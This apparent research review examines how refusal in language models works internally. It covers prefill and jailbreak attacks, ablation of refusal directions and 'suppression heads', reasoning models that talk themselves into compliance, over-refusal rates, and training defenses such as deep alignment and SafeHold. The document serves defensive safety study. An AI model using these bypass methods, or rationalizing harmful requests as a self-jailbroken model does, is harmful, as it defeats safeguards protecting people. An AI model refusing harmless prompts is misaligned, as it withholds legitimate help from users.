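At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. If removing attention to the opening makes the compliant next word less likely, other words must become more likely. Kwon measured what fraction of the lost probability went to words that begin a refusal:

fraction = (rise in probability of refusal words) / (fall in probability of the compliant word)

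In the small chat model, the compliant word lost 5.6 percentage points and refusal words gained about 1.3, or 24% of that loss. In the base model, the compliant word lost 17 points, but refusal words gained only about half a point, or 3% of the loss. The control raised refusal words by only 0.1 points in the chat model.

Safety training therefore adds a tendency to refuse that appears when the opening loses influence. The fraction of lost compliant probability that went to refusal words was eight times as large in the chat model as in the base model, but this exaggerates the difference because the base model lost much more compliant probability. In percentage points, refusal words gained only two to three times as much in the chat model. In both models, most of the lost probability went to words that neither refused nor continued the compliant answer.

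This tendency is the part of the result that active suppression could still explain. The opening may have been making refusal words less likely, so that they recovered when it lost influence. Or refusal may be the chat model's next most likely reply to a harmful request, and it became more likely because compliance became less likely. Kwon acknowledges that the measurement cannot distinguish between these explanations. One proposed test would train matched copies of a model to refuse up to different depths in a reply, then repeat the attention cut in each. If the effect of the cut changed with the safety training, ordinary continuation could not fully explain the result.

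### The route through the MLPs

Most replies did not turn into refusals even without attention to the opening words, so a safety-specific mechanism might lie elsewhere. The MLPs are the obvious candidates, since Weng and colleagues found that they contribute much of the push towards refusal just before the first word of an answer.

Kwon recorded the average MLP outputs at the early response tokens with and without the forced opening, then added the difference between the two averages while the model wrote a compliant response. This reduced harmful content in the small base model from 68% to 48%, a drop about 16 points larger than a random vector caused. In the chat model, it raised refusal from 3% to 47%.

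The added vector came partly from replies in which the model was refusing, so it may have carried the outcome of a decision made elsewhere. The second result therefore does not show that the MLPs were computing a refusal that the opening had blocked. The refuse-state vector has a similar limitation.

A more precise test used path patching, which changes the information on one route through a model and keeps the other routes as they were. An MLP depends on the opening only through what attention has already added to the activation. Kwon isolated this influence in three steps:

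1. Let the model write a compliant reply and keep that text fixed.
2. Run the text with attention to the opening removed at the early response tokens, and save the input to the MLP in every layer.
3. Run the text again with attention intact, but give the MLPs the saved inputs at those tokens.

In the last run, everything outside the MLPs kept its normal value, so any change in the predictions had to come through the MLPs. The compliant next word lost 21 percentage points of probability in the chat model and 25 in the base model. With inputs saved from the control cut, the losses were only 7 and 5 points. Much of the opening's influence therefore passes through the MLPs, again with or without safety training.

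The fraction of the freed probability that went to refusal words was only 0.007 in the chat model and 0.001 in the base model, compared with 0.24 for the attention cut. Kwon infers that the chat model's tendency to refuse does not pass through the MLPs at these tokens.

That inference is less secure than the finding about compliance. Because the text stayed fixed, every prediction followed another compliant word, so a refusal could not build up over several words. Kwon notes that the method could miss a small effect of this kind. Applying the full attention cut to the same fixed text would test this. If the refusal fraction also fell close to zero, the fixed text would explain the low fraction, and the MLPs might still contribute.

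The test also doesn't contradict Weng and colleagues, because it did not change the MLPs at the assistant header or the opening. The MLPs may push towards refusal before the first word but barely do so once a compliant answer has begun.

### Competition between attention heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a related attack that also exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They searched Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for individual attention heads that affect whether the attack works.

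They first identified heads with a large influence on the model's predictions, then set the output of each to zero. If the attack succeeded more often without a head, they called it a safety head. If it succeeded less often, they called it a continuation head. Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. In Llama-2, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

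Deng and colleagues conclude that a drive to continue the text competes with the safety behavior that models learn in training. Their experiments support competition but don't show that the continuation heads suppress the safety heads, because two groups of heads can push the next word in opposite directions without either changing the other's output. To demonstrate suppression, researchers would need to show that the continuation heads weaken what the safety heads contribute. The study also didn't test base models, so it doesn't establish whether the continuation heads have the same effect without safety training.

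The safety heads had different roles in the two models. Switching them off in Llama-2 reduced the share of harmful requests that the model recognized as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, recognition stayed at 97.1%, and the heads seemed to affect refusal instead. A forced opening could therefore compete with information about harm in Llama-2 and with the decision to refuse in Qwen.

### A distinct mechanism for writing harmful content

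If refusal loses to a harmful continuation, the two may depend on different parts of the model. Orgad and colleagues tested this by removing weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training. They took harmful answers from versions of each model that no longer refused and defined the loss L as the negative log-probability of the answer given the request. For each weight W, they estimated the effect of setting it to zero:

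change in L ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W

If removing a weight raises the loss, that weight was helping the model write the harmful answer. The researchers removed the weights with the largest estimated increases, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. The removed weights made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or at most 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

They also made versions with the refusal weights removed. The table shows how often each version refused a direct request and how harmful its answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmfulness scores come from tests with a prefill in the first two rows and without one in the last row.

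| Weights removed | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness | Qwen2.5-14B, refusal | Qwen2.5-14B, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0.55 | 100% | 0.17 |
| For harmful answers | 99% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| For refusal | 6% | 0.73 | 4% | 0.78 |

Each ability can therefore remain when the other is damaged. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect, so the result depends on which weights the researchers removed.

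The models often returned to refusing even after a harmful prefill, which could explain the low scores in the second row. The researchers therefore removed both sets of weights and also used a prefill. On a separate set of harmful requests, Llama's harmfulness score was 0.35, down from 0.67 with only the refusal weights removed. Many of the remaining replies were broken or repetitive text. Refusal cannot explain this reduction, although about half of the harmfulness remained.

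The study also reports little overlap between the weights for refusal and those for harmful answers, but this is weaker evidence than the changes in behavior. To remove refusal, the researchers selected weights by the opposite sign of the score they used for harmful answers, so no weight could be in both sets.

Those changes also show that refusal and harmful continuation, though partly separate, affect each other. After the researchers removed the weights for harmful answers, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. They infer that some of these weights normally inhibit refusal, which would be a form of suppression. But removing the weights could also have increased refusals by weakening the tendency to answer, which competes with refusal.

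The weights behind refusals and those behind harmful answers are also spread differently through the network. Removing the refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as removing them everywhere. For the harmful-answer weights, this took a range covering half of the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the two Qwen models. Kwon found no single attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B whose removal reduced refusal, and removing the attention from a whole middle layer didn't reduce it either. Kwon's results are compatible with those of Orgad and colleagues, who removed weights from both attention and MLPs across several neighboring layers.

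Safety training seems to create much of the separation. The researchers could reduce harmfulness after a prefill by 92.2% in the Llama chat model but by only 47.5% in its base model when they allowed a loss of at most five percentage points on a general-knowledge test. So base models rely more on the same weights for harmful text as for any other text, which fits Kwon's account of ordinary continuation.

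The separation also depends on model size. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5B Qwen chat model, and could do so in the 7B model only with a substantial loss of general ability. Kwon ran most of the attention experiments on the 1.5B model, so those experiments may describe a simpler case than larger chat models, where harmful continuation has become partly distinct from ordinary continuation.

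## The signal across a model's written reasoning

Kwon's test replies were short, and the long answers in the J-Anchor experiments came from a different model. Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, so researchers can track a signal through a long text without forcing an opening on the model. The special template tokens that close the reasoning are the same in every reply, which reduces the confound from wording at that point.

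Reasoning differs from a compliant response because a model can write a page about how it might help and then refuse. The signal during the reasoning therefore means little without the answer that follows.

### A sharp drop at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a single activation h:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The refusal examples were harmful AdvBench requests that the model had declined with a stock phrase. The compliance examples were harmless requests and answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The researchers ran each request through the model with its reasoning and the closing tokens, then took the last layer's activation at the final token. With 256 examples, the probe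 was over 95% accurate on held-out cases.

The study covered ten open reasoning models, including QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Phi-4-Reasoning and three distilled DeepSeek models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its large model R1. The researchers applied the probe to every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning, and rescaled the token positions in each sequence to run from 0 to 100.

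In the models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose at first, stayed high through the reasoning, and then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, where the template closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. Before the drop, the poorly aligned models scored about as high as well-aligned models from the same family. The researchers conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse while they reason, and that something suppresses the intention just before the answer.

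### Whether the probe works in the middle of the reasoning

The low score at the end is expected from an accurate probe, because the probe was trained to predict refusal at exactly that token and the poorly aligned models go on to comply. The evidence for suppression therefore depends on the high scores earlier, at tokens unlike any in the probe's training data.

Also, every refused request in the training data was harmful and every answered one was harmless, so the probe could have separated them by detecting harm. At the final token, it evidently detects something more, because it gives low scores to harmful requests that the model is about to answer. No such check exists in the middle of the reasoning, where a high score might mean only that the model is writing about something dangerous. Scores on ordinary prompts don't help settle this, since those prompts involve neither harm nor refusal.

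Readings at single tokens can also be unstable. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes on seven reasoning models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. When they read the probe one token at a time, its output changed by an average of 0.26 between neighboring tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes that used only the last token had an average AUC of 0.72, while probes that kept the highest value of each feature over the whole text reached 0.925.

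The gap was smaller when the researchers trained the probes on the model's own replies, as Yin and colleagues did for refusals. With this training, the AUC for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which both studies tested, was 0.833 with the last token and 0.971 with the whole text. The smoothness of the high scores is weak evidence that the individual readings are steady, because a curve averaged over many requests can look smooth even if those readings jump around.

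A fixed probe may also lose its meaning as the text continues. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Steering along one direction can also have very different effects at different points. Training a new probe at each stage of the reasoning would test for this, if the training data included only harmful requests, some refused and some answered.

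In an experiment that does not depend on the probe, Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted the closing tokens and made the model answer immediately. Shorter reasoning led to more refusals and a smaller drop in the score. The closing tokens were the same each time, so the reasoning must contribute to the loss of refusal. The model may build up reasons to comply that the probe detects only when the closing tokens collect them, much as template tokens collect information from the request in ordinary chat models.

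### The attention heads behind the drop

To find out what lowers the score, Yin and colleagues examined each attention head at the closing tokens. They took the vector Δh that a single head adds to the residual stream, left out all the other heads, and applied the probe without its final conversion to a probability:

contribution = w · Δh + b

Most heads had little effect, but a small number, mainly in the deeper layers, pushed the score strongly towards compliance. The researchers named these refusal suppression heads. The method measures only a head's direct contribution, not any effect that later layers produce from its output.

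The researchers then removed these heads by setting their output to zero. Removing 3% of the heads brought attack success, the share of replies a safety classifier rated harmful, below 10%. In the study's other tests, two of the distilled models gave harmful replies to 19% to 38% of requests without any intervention. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate replies at this setting because removing many heads can make the text collapse.

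This is good evidence that the heads affect harmful answers, but weaker evidence that they do so by causing the drop. The ablation changes each head's output at every token, so it may also change the model's written reasoning. The model could then refuse because it reasoned differently. Removing the heads only at the closing tokens, with the reasoning held fixed, would separate the two effects. The researchers describe no comparison with random heads.

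The study also used the size of the drop to select training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drop, out of 40,000, lowered attack success to between 3% and 6%, nearly as good as training on the full set. The study does not compare this with fine-tuning on 700 random examples, which might have worked too.

### A low signal from the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a different pattern in three distilled DeepSeek models, all of which Yin and colleagues had also studied. They paired each one with an ordinary chat model from the same family. In the chat model, they identified 200 attention heads that favor refusal, removed them, and measured how the activations changed at each layer. This gave a refusal vector vₗ for every layer l. They then averaged the projections over all L layers at each token t:

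Sₜ = (1/L) Σₗ hₗ,ₜ · vₗ

The vectors affect refusal in the reasoning models. In the distilled Llama model, adding them lowered attack success from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%.

While processing a harmful request, the two models in each pair had fairly similar projections. At the first generated token, the projection stayed high in the chat model and fell sharply in the reasoning model. The researchers measured this change by dividing the increase in the gap between the two models by the average size of the four projections. The gap grew by 189% of that average for the Llama pair, 100% for the 14B Qwen pair and only 20% for the 7B Qwen pair.

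The two models also begin with different words, the same confound as in the measurements of forced openings. The distilled models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they refuse later. The distilled Llama model showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests too. The distilled 7B Qwen model did not, but its drop on harmful requests was the smallest relative to its chat model.

Intervening at the first token nevertheless had a large effect. On the StrongREJECT requests, adding the refusal vectors at that token alone cut attack success from 49.2% to 15.0% in the distilled 7B Qwen model and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the Llama model. Making the reasoning begin with the word "Safety" had a similar effect, lowering attack success to 20.1% and 4.5%, respectively. The test had no matched random control.

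Kwon added the refusal direction at the start of a prefilled response, and this restored few refusals, but the model had already started to give the answer. At its first token, a reasoning model has not yet written any of its reasoning, so a small change there can lead to a different line of thought. The model then builds on that new text, so the effect continues without further intervention.

The low projection is harder to reconcile with the high refusal score that Yin and colleagues measured in the same models. Both can be correct, because their probe may respond to the harmful subject of the reasoning, while the projection may reflect how close the model is to the wording of a refusal. In that case, neither directly measures whether the model will refuse.

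### Finding where the outcome is settled

A model's replies are more direct evidence. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, they generated five separate chains of reasoning, then five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

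If the outcome is fixed before the model starts reasoning, answers should vary as much within one piece of reasoning as across all five. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | All answers to a request | Answers from the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
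| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of the reduction is a sampling effect, because the standard deviation of five answers tends to be lower than that of 25. If a model had a 10% chance of complying fully, whatever it had written in its reasoning, the average standard deviation would be about 0.17 over five answers and 0.28 over 25. This effect could account for much of the change in Qwen3-8B, but it cannot explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, where the outcome is almost fixed once the reasoning is complete.

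To locate the change within the reasoning, Yamaguchi and colleagues split it into sentences and proceeded as follows:

1. Give the model the request alone and let it generate the reasoning and answer ten times.
2. Do the same with the first sentence of the original reasoning already in place.
3. Add the next sentence and repeat, until the reasoning is complete.
4. Compare how much the ten outcomes vary at each stage.

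When the outcomes stop varying, the text so far has determined whether the model refuses. The method doesn't require a probe or an assumption about which direction represents refusal.

In the distilled Llama model, the variation fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually throughout the reasoning. This may be because the distilled model learned to imitate finished reasoning, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety rules. But the models also differ in size, and each had its own set of test requests. For each model, the researchers chose 32 requests that it could either refuse or answer depending on its reasoning, so the results don't cover the many requests that a model always refuses or always answers.

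Small differences in the first sentence could determine whether the distilled Llama model complied. For one request, its compliance score averaged 0.00 over 15 attempts when the first sentence described someone else asking the question, and 0.98 when the model took up the question as its own. The same sentences had similar effects on the distilled 7B Qwen model, which scored 0.13 and 1.00. Both models were trained on R1's reasoning, which may explain why they respond to the same cues.

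This result fits the low signal at the first token better than it fits a late drop. If one sentence settles the outcome, the model is already heading towards compliance while Yin and colleagues' probe still gives a high refusal score. The evidence is limited because the outcomes of these requests were unusually easy to change, and an outcome that looks settled could still depend on what happens at the closing tokens.

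### A direction from the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed two refusal directions, one from the template tokens at the end of the request and one averaged over all the reasoning tokens. They generally had a low cosine similarity. In the distilled Llama model, ablating the reasoning direction lowered refusal on a broad test set from 38.7% to 0.4%, while ablating the template direction lowered it to 10.1%. This supports the concern that a direction computed before the reply begins may be incomplete later on, at least in that model. The difference between the two ablations was much smaller in the other three models.

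The interventions also reduced performance on reasoning benchmarks, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. In GPT-OSS-20B, nearly 40% of the reasoning in one test did not finish after the researchers ablated the template direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removes refusal from this model while leaving its text coherent. The direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals, and one from the last reasoning token reversed none. A direction averaged over the reasoning removed 88%, but only by making the text incoherent.

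Yamaguchi and colleagues, by contrast, report that refusal in GPT-OSS-20B fell from 93.4% to 3.5% when they used a direction extracted from the model's reasoning. Different requests and different standards for coherent text could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a projection onto one direction is a doubtful measure of refusal in GPT-OSS-20B.

### What the written text carries

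The regeneration experiments show that reasoning can determine the outcome, but not whether the words alone do this or the activations computed over them also matter. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in the distilled Llama model, using 100 harmful requests that it always refused. They shifted the model's activations away from refusal, varied what happened to the reasoning, and used a safety classifier to judge whether the model complied.

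| Activations | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Shifted | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Shifted | Removed | 70% |
| Shifted | Rewritten during the shift | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten version | 48% |

When the original reasoning was kept, the shift reversed fewer than half of the refusals. A direction taken from the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the request reversed only slightly more, 43%. When the model could rewrite its reasoning during the shift, nearly all of the refusals disappeared. The last row is the clearest evidence that the decision depends partly on the text. The activations were back to normal, but the model still complied with about half as many requests as when the shift was active.

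The result resembles the effect of a forced opening, except that the model wrote the text itself. Words in the context continue to favor one outcome even after their original cause is gone. That outcome can be refusal as well as compliance, since the original reasoning here helped the model keep refusing. Removing reasoning increased compliance here, whereas shortening it increased refusal in Yin and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the reasoning here came from refusals, while the models in their experiment often reasoned their way to compliance.

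The 70% figure needs more caution than the others because the researchers do not report how often the model complies with no reasoning and no shift, so part of the increase may come from the missing reasoning alone. They also tried the shift at many layers and reported the highest rates, which could inflate all three results that involve it. They tested only one model with 8 billion parameters.

The study also found that searching for stock phrases misses many refusals in reasoning models. On 50 hand-labeled replies, the search detected only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84%. Phrase counts may therefore miss most of the refusals that an intervention restores in these models.

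### Changes at particular sentences

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, looked for the sentences that move a model towards compliance. Their main model, s1.1-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of scientific and other reasoning. This harmless training made it much more likely to answer harmful requests. Its reasoning often identified a request as harmful, then gave an innocent reason for it, such as that the user might be a researcher.

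The researchers computed one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm, meaning how harmful the model takes the request to be. They measured compliance and perceived harm before and after each self-justifying sentence in 102 examples. On average, compliance rose by 3.1 and perceived harm fell by 2.9. As a control, they went back to the same point and regenerated the sentence until it contained no self-justification. Compliance then changed by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1.

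Because the earlier text was identical, the difference must come from the sentence. The difference could still reflect the sentence's wording more than a lasting change in the model, since a remark about an innocent researcher should register as less harmful. Yong and Bach therefore added the perceived-harm direction at all layers after the self-justifying sentence. The model outlined how to carry out the harmful request in about 90% of cases without the addition, and it refused more often as the addition was made stronger.

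In this experiment, the signal restored refusal partway through the model's own text. The self-justifying sentence stayed in the context, but the model could still argue against it in later reasoning. In one example, it discussed the danger of the request and then declined. A model that has already begun its final answer has less opportunity to do this, so the result may not carry over to a compliant response. The experiment also lacked a matched random control.

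### Sharp drops, gradual weakening and low starts

The signal can also weaken with length. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the projection onto the refusal direction in Qwen3-14B fell as benign reasoning grew longer. A gradual decline would fit dilution, in which the request receives a smaller share of attention as other text accumulates. A sharp drop at the closing tokens points to something specific to the end of the reasoning, such as the heads that Yin and colleagues identified. A low value from the first token suggests that the way the model begins is enough to weaken the signal. The forced openings in chat models most resemble this last case.

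Averages can make these patterns look alike. If the signal fell from 1 to 0 at a single sentence in each of ten replies, but at a different sentence in each, the average would decline gradually. Yong and Bach's results make this a realistic possibility, and plots of individual replies would reveal it.

Rescaling can also hide an effect of length. When researchers stretch replies of 200 and 2,000 tokens to the same scale, the halfway point is token 100 in one and token 1,000 in the other. If the signal weakens with each token, the average at that point mixes a strong signal with a weak one. Yin and colleagues' curves are well suited to showing a drop at the end, but not to showing whether longer reasoning weakens the signal. Plotting the same replies twice, by tokens from the start and by tokens from the end, would show both.

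Each pattern also implies a different result from adding the signal back. If the model loses the signal only at the closing tokens, adding it there should restore refusal even with the reasoning held fixed. If the signal weakens as the reasoning gets longer, longer reasoning should require a stronger addition. If the signal is low from the start, adding it early should work best, because the model can then write different reasoning. The effect of adding refusal vectors at the first token supports the last prediction, but Yong and Bach's experiment shows that later additions can also help.

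Yang, Meier and colleagues' results suggest that adding the refusal direction only at the closing tokens would often fail. Their shift covered every token, yet it usually failed when the original reasoning was kept. They were turning refusals into compliance, however, and the opposite change might be easier or harder. A direct test would leave reasoning that leads to a harmful answer unchanged and add the refusal direction only at the closing tokens.

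## Training models to refuse after they have begun to comply

Adding a refusal signal shows what a finished model can still do, but training can also show why the model keeps complying after a forced opening. Training on a few hundred examples of late refusal greatly reduces this failure, so it is at least partly learned and depends on the kinds of reply the model saw in training, rather than being an unavoidable result of predicting text. It is much less clear what this training changes inside the model.

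### Deep alignment

Qi and colleagues proposed deep alignment in 2024, after finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. In a schematic training example, the request is harmful, and the reply begins "Here is a complete guide. Step 1: Start by", breaks off, and continues "I cannot fulfill this request." The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize the average of

loss = −α · log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) − (1 − α) · log P(normal answer | harmless request)

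with α set to 0.2. In half of the harmful examples k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful opening appears only as context, so the model learns to refuse after it but not to write it. For the harmless requests, the researchers used the model's own earlier answers, to keep the rest of its behavior the same.

The training used only 256 harmful examples. It cut the rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% when the reply started with a 5-token harmful opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a 40-token opening. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%, although these are added to the prompt, not the reply. Such suffixes usually work by making the model begin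 with something like "Sure, here is", so a model that can recover from that opening should resist them better.

The training works less well on longer harmful openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a deep-aligned Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but only about half the time after 500. The original model almost never refused after 500 tokens, so the training still carried over to openings much longer than its examples.

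The late refusals were also easy to remove. Just 50 steps of further training on harmless Alpaca instructions cut the refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. The model still kept information about harm, as it did after harmful fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of the Alpaca training, a probe at an inserted assistant header still caught over 99% of harmful answers at that depth. *Any-Depth Alignment* attributes the loss of late refusals to a conflict between the two kinds of training, since ordinary instruction training rewards finishing an answer smoothly and deep alignment rewards breaking it off.

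Reasoning models need to recover from much longer misleading text. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that starts half of the safety exercises with 500 words of misleading reasoning. This reasoning leads towards complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Only the text that the model writes afterwards counts in training, so the model gets practice at recovering, which ordinary reinforcement learning rarely provides.

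### Refusing without the refusal direction

A model could also learn to refuse in the middle of an answer by relying less on the refusal direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested a method called DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random during training. They computed the direction once, using Arditi and colleagues' procedure, and then changed the activations as follows:

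x′ = x − q · m · (x · r̂)r̂

Here q is drawn once per layer and m once per token within each layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the removal happens only when both are 1. The researchers set p = 0.5, so the removal affects about a quarter of all layer-token pairs. They applied it to the residual stream and separately to the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP parts, in both the request and the reply.

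The training objective closely follows deep alignment:

loss = −α · log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) − (1 − α) · log P(correct reply | request)

α is again 0.2, but the harmful openings are only 20 to 25 tokens long. The correct reply is a refusal for a harmful request and an answer for a harmless one. The random removal applies to both terms, so the model can't simply learn to refuse whenever the direction is missing.

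*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced an earlier form of this training. It also reports that harmless requests in Llama-3-8B do not have a projection near zero onto the refusal direction, so removing the direction may put the model in an unusual state instead of simulating its state on a harmless request.

Xie and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 chosen to discourage unnecessary refusals. The table shows the percentage of prefills that led to a harmful answer. The three trained versions used the same data.

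| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | With harmful openings | With harmful openings and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 86.8 | 82.7 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 30.1 | 64.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8 | 91.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 17.5 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Extra training on ordinary refusals did little against prefills, and in Llama-2 it made the problem worse. Adding harmful openings to the refusal examples almost eliminated harmful answers in all four models. This is better evidence that examples of late refusal matter than the original deep alignment result, because the comparison model received the same amount of safety data without them.

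The removal can also explain little of the results in the table. To separate its effect from that of the harmful openings, Xie and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3 8B with the removal but without the openings. They tested each version with a prefill and, separately, by ablating the refusal direction while the model replied, recomputing the direction for each trained version. The figures are again percentages of harmful answers.

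| Training of Llama-3 8B | After a prefill | With the direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Harmful openings only | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| Removal only | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each part of the training protects against one kind of attack and does almost nothing against the other. The version trained with removal only still refused when the refusal direction was ablated, but it complied after a prefill as often as a model with ordinary refusal training. If a prefill worked only by weakening that direction, this model should have kept refusing.

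The missing-signal explanation could still hold if the model learned a second refusal signal and the prefill weakens that one too. Models may well be able to learn several. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method based on this idea. The method removes every previously identified refusal direction during training, so the model has to develop another.

Training on harmful openings may not always be enough, either. Xie and colleagues tested a variant that recomputed the direction during training instead of fixing it beforehand. This variant apparently kept the harmful openings, but prefills succeeded 76.2% of the time. The researchers had found that directions computed this way were unstable, and removing the wrong direction may have disrupted the training.

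Over-refusal varied by model. On 200 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, Llama-3 trained with DeepRefusal refused 29.0%, Llama-2 21.5%, Mistral 8.5% and Gemma 30.5%. Compared with training on harmful openings alone, also removing the refusal direction raised the rate by 9 points in Llama-3 and 2 points in Gemma, but lowered it by more than 20 points in the other two. More removal raised Llama-3's rate further, to 49.5% at p = 1. Xie and colleagues give no rates for the original models, so the training's full effect on over-refusal is unknown. Llama-3's score for conversation quality also fell, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, but ordinary refusal training had already lowered it to 6.27.

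### When a refusal turns into compliance

Deep alignment shows that a model can start to comply and then refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found in November 2026 that the opposite can also happen. The study concerns companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may be harmful. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 300 harmful examples, then measured its probability of opening with a refusal to each of 110 harmful requests.

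| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Replies that turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Even when the model was almost certain to begin with a refusal, most replies went on to give harmful content. The probability of a complete refusal is a product, like the probability of a complete harmful answer:

P(complete refusal) = P(refusal opening) × P(rest of the refusal | refusal opening)

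In the last group, the first factor was at least 0.9, but at most 10 of the 32 replies can have remained refusals. The harmful fine-tuning had lowered the second factor much more than the first.

The researchers' defense, SafeHold, protects both factors while the model trains on the customer's data. It adds two terms to the usual loss:

loss = (loss on the customer's data) + 0.6 · (change in first-token predictions) + 1.0 · (loss on a complete refusal)

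The second term is the KL divergence between the model's current predictions for the first token of a reply and its predictions before fine-tuning. The third covers every token of a fixed two-sentence refusal. Both use the same eight harmful requests throughout.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on harmful data with different parts of this loss and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. The table shows the average share of harmful replies, which was 52.0% before any fine-tuning.

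| Safety terms during fine-tuning | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| First-token predictions | 71.9% |
| First-token predictions and the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Complete refusal | 43.3% |
| First-token predictions and complete refusal | 23.1% |

Training on the complete refusal instead of only its first token reduced harmful replies by almost 39 percentage points. Harmful replies fell for every model and test set, which partly makes up for using a single random seed. SafeHold models refused only 2.7% of harmless but alarming prompts on average.

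A reply that opens by complying or refusing therefore need not continue that way. Qi and colleagues found that base models usually kept refusing after "I apologize, but I cannot", while the fine-tuned coding model often did not. How strongly an opening affects the rest of the reply depends on which continuations training has made likely.

SafeHold provides less evidence about recovery from a compliant response. Its training examples never start with harmful text, and the researchers did not test prefills. A model could learn to finish every refusal it begins and still be unable to start refusing partway through an answer.

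### Whether training keeps the signal from weakening

Qi and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and the SafeHold researchers all report changes in behavior, but none of them measured the refusal direction along a response before and after training. A literature search in December 2026 found no study that did. The better behavior therefore does not show that the refusal signal stopped weakening.

Some of the existing measurements do extend into the response, but they are of the model's predictions. Qi and colleagues repeated their comparison with the base model on the same harmful answers, and after deep alignment the KL divergence was much higher over the later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that introduces training examples in stages. At each token of a harmful answer, it measures how much safety training lowered the token's log-probability:

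δₜ = log P(token t before safety training) − log P(token t after safety training)

Between tokens 20 and 100, the average was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with a standard one. Each model was given the same text, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. But a model can make a harmful token less likely without any increase in the refusal direction, for instance by giving a vaguer answer.

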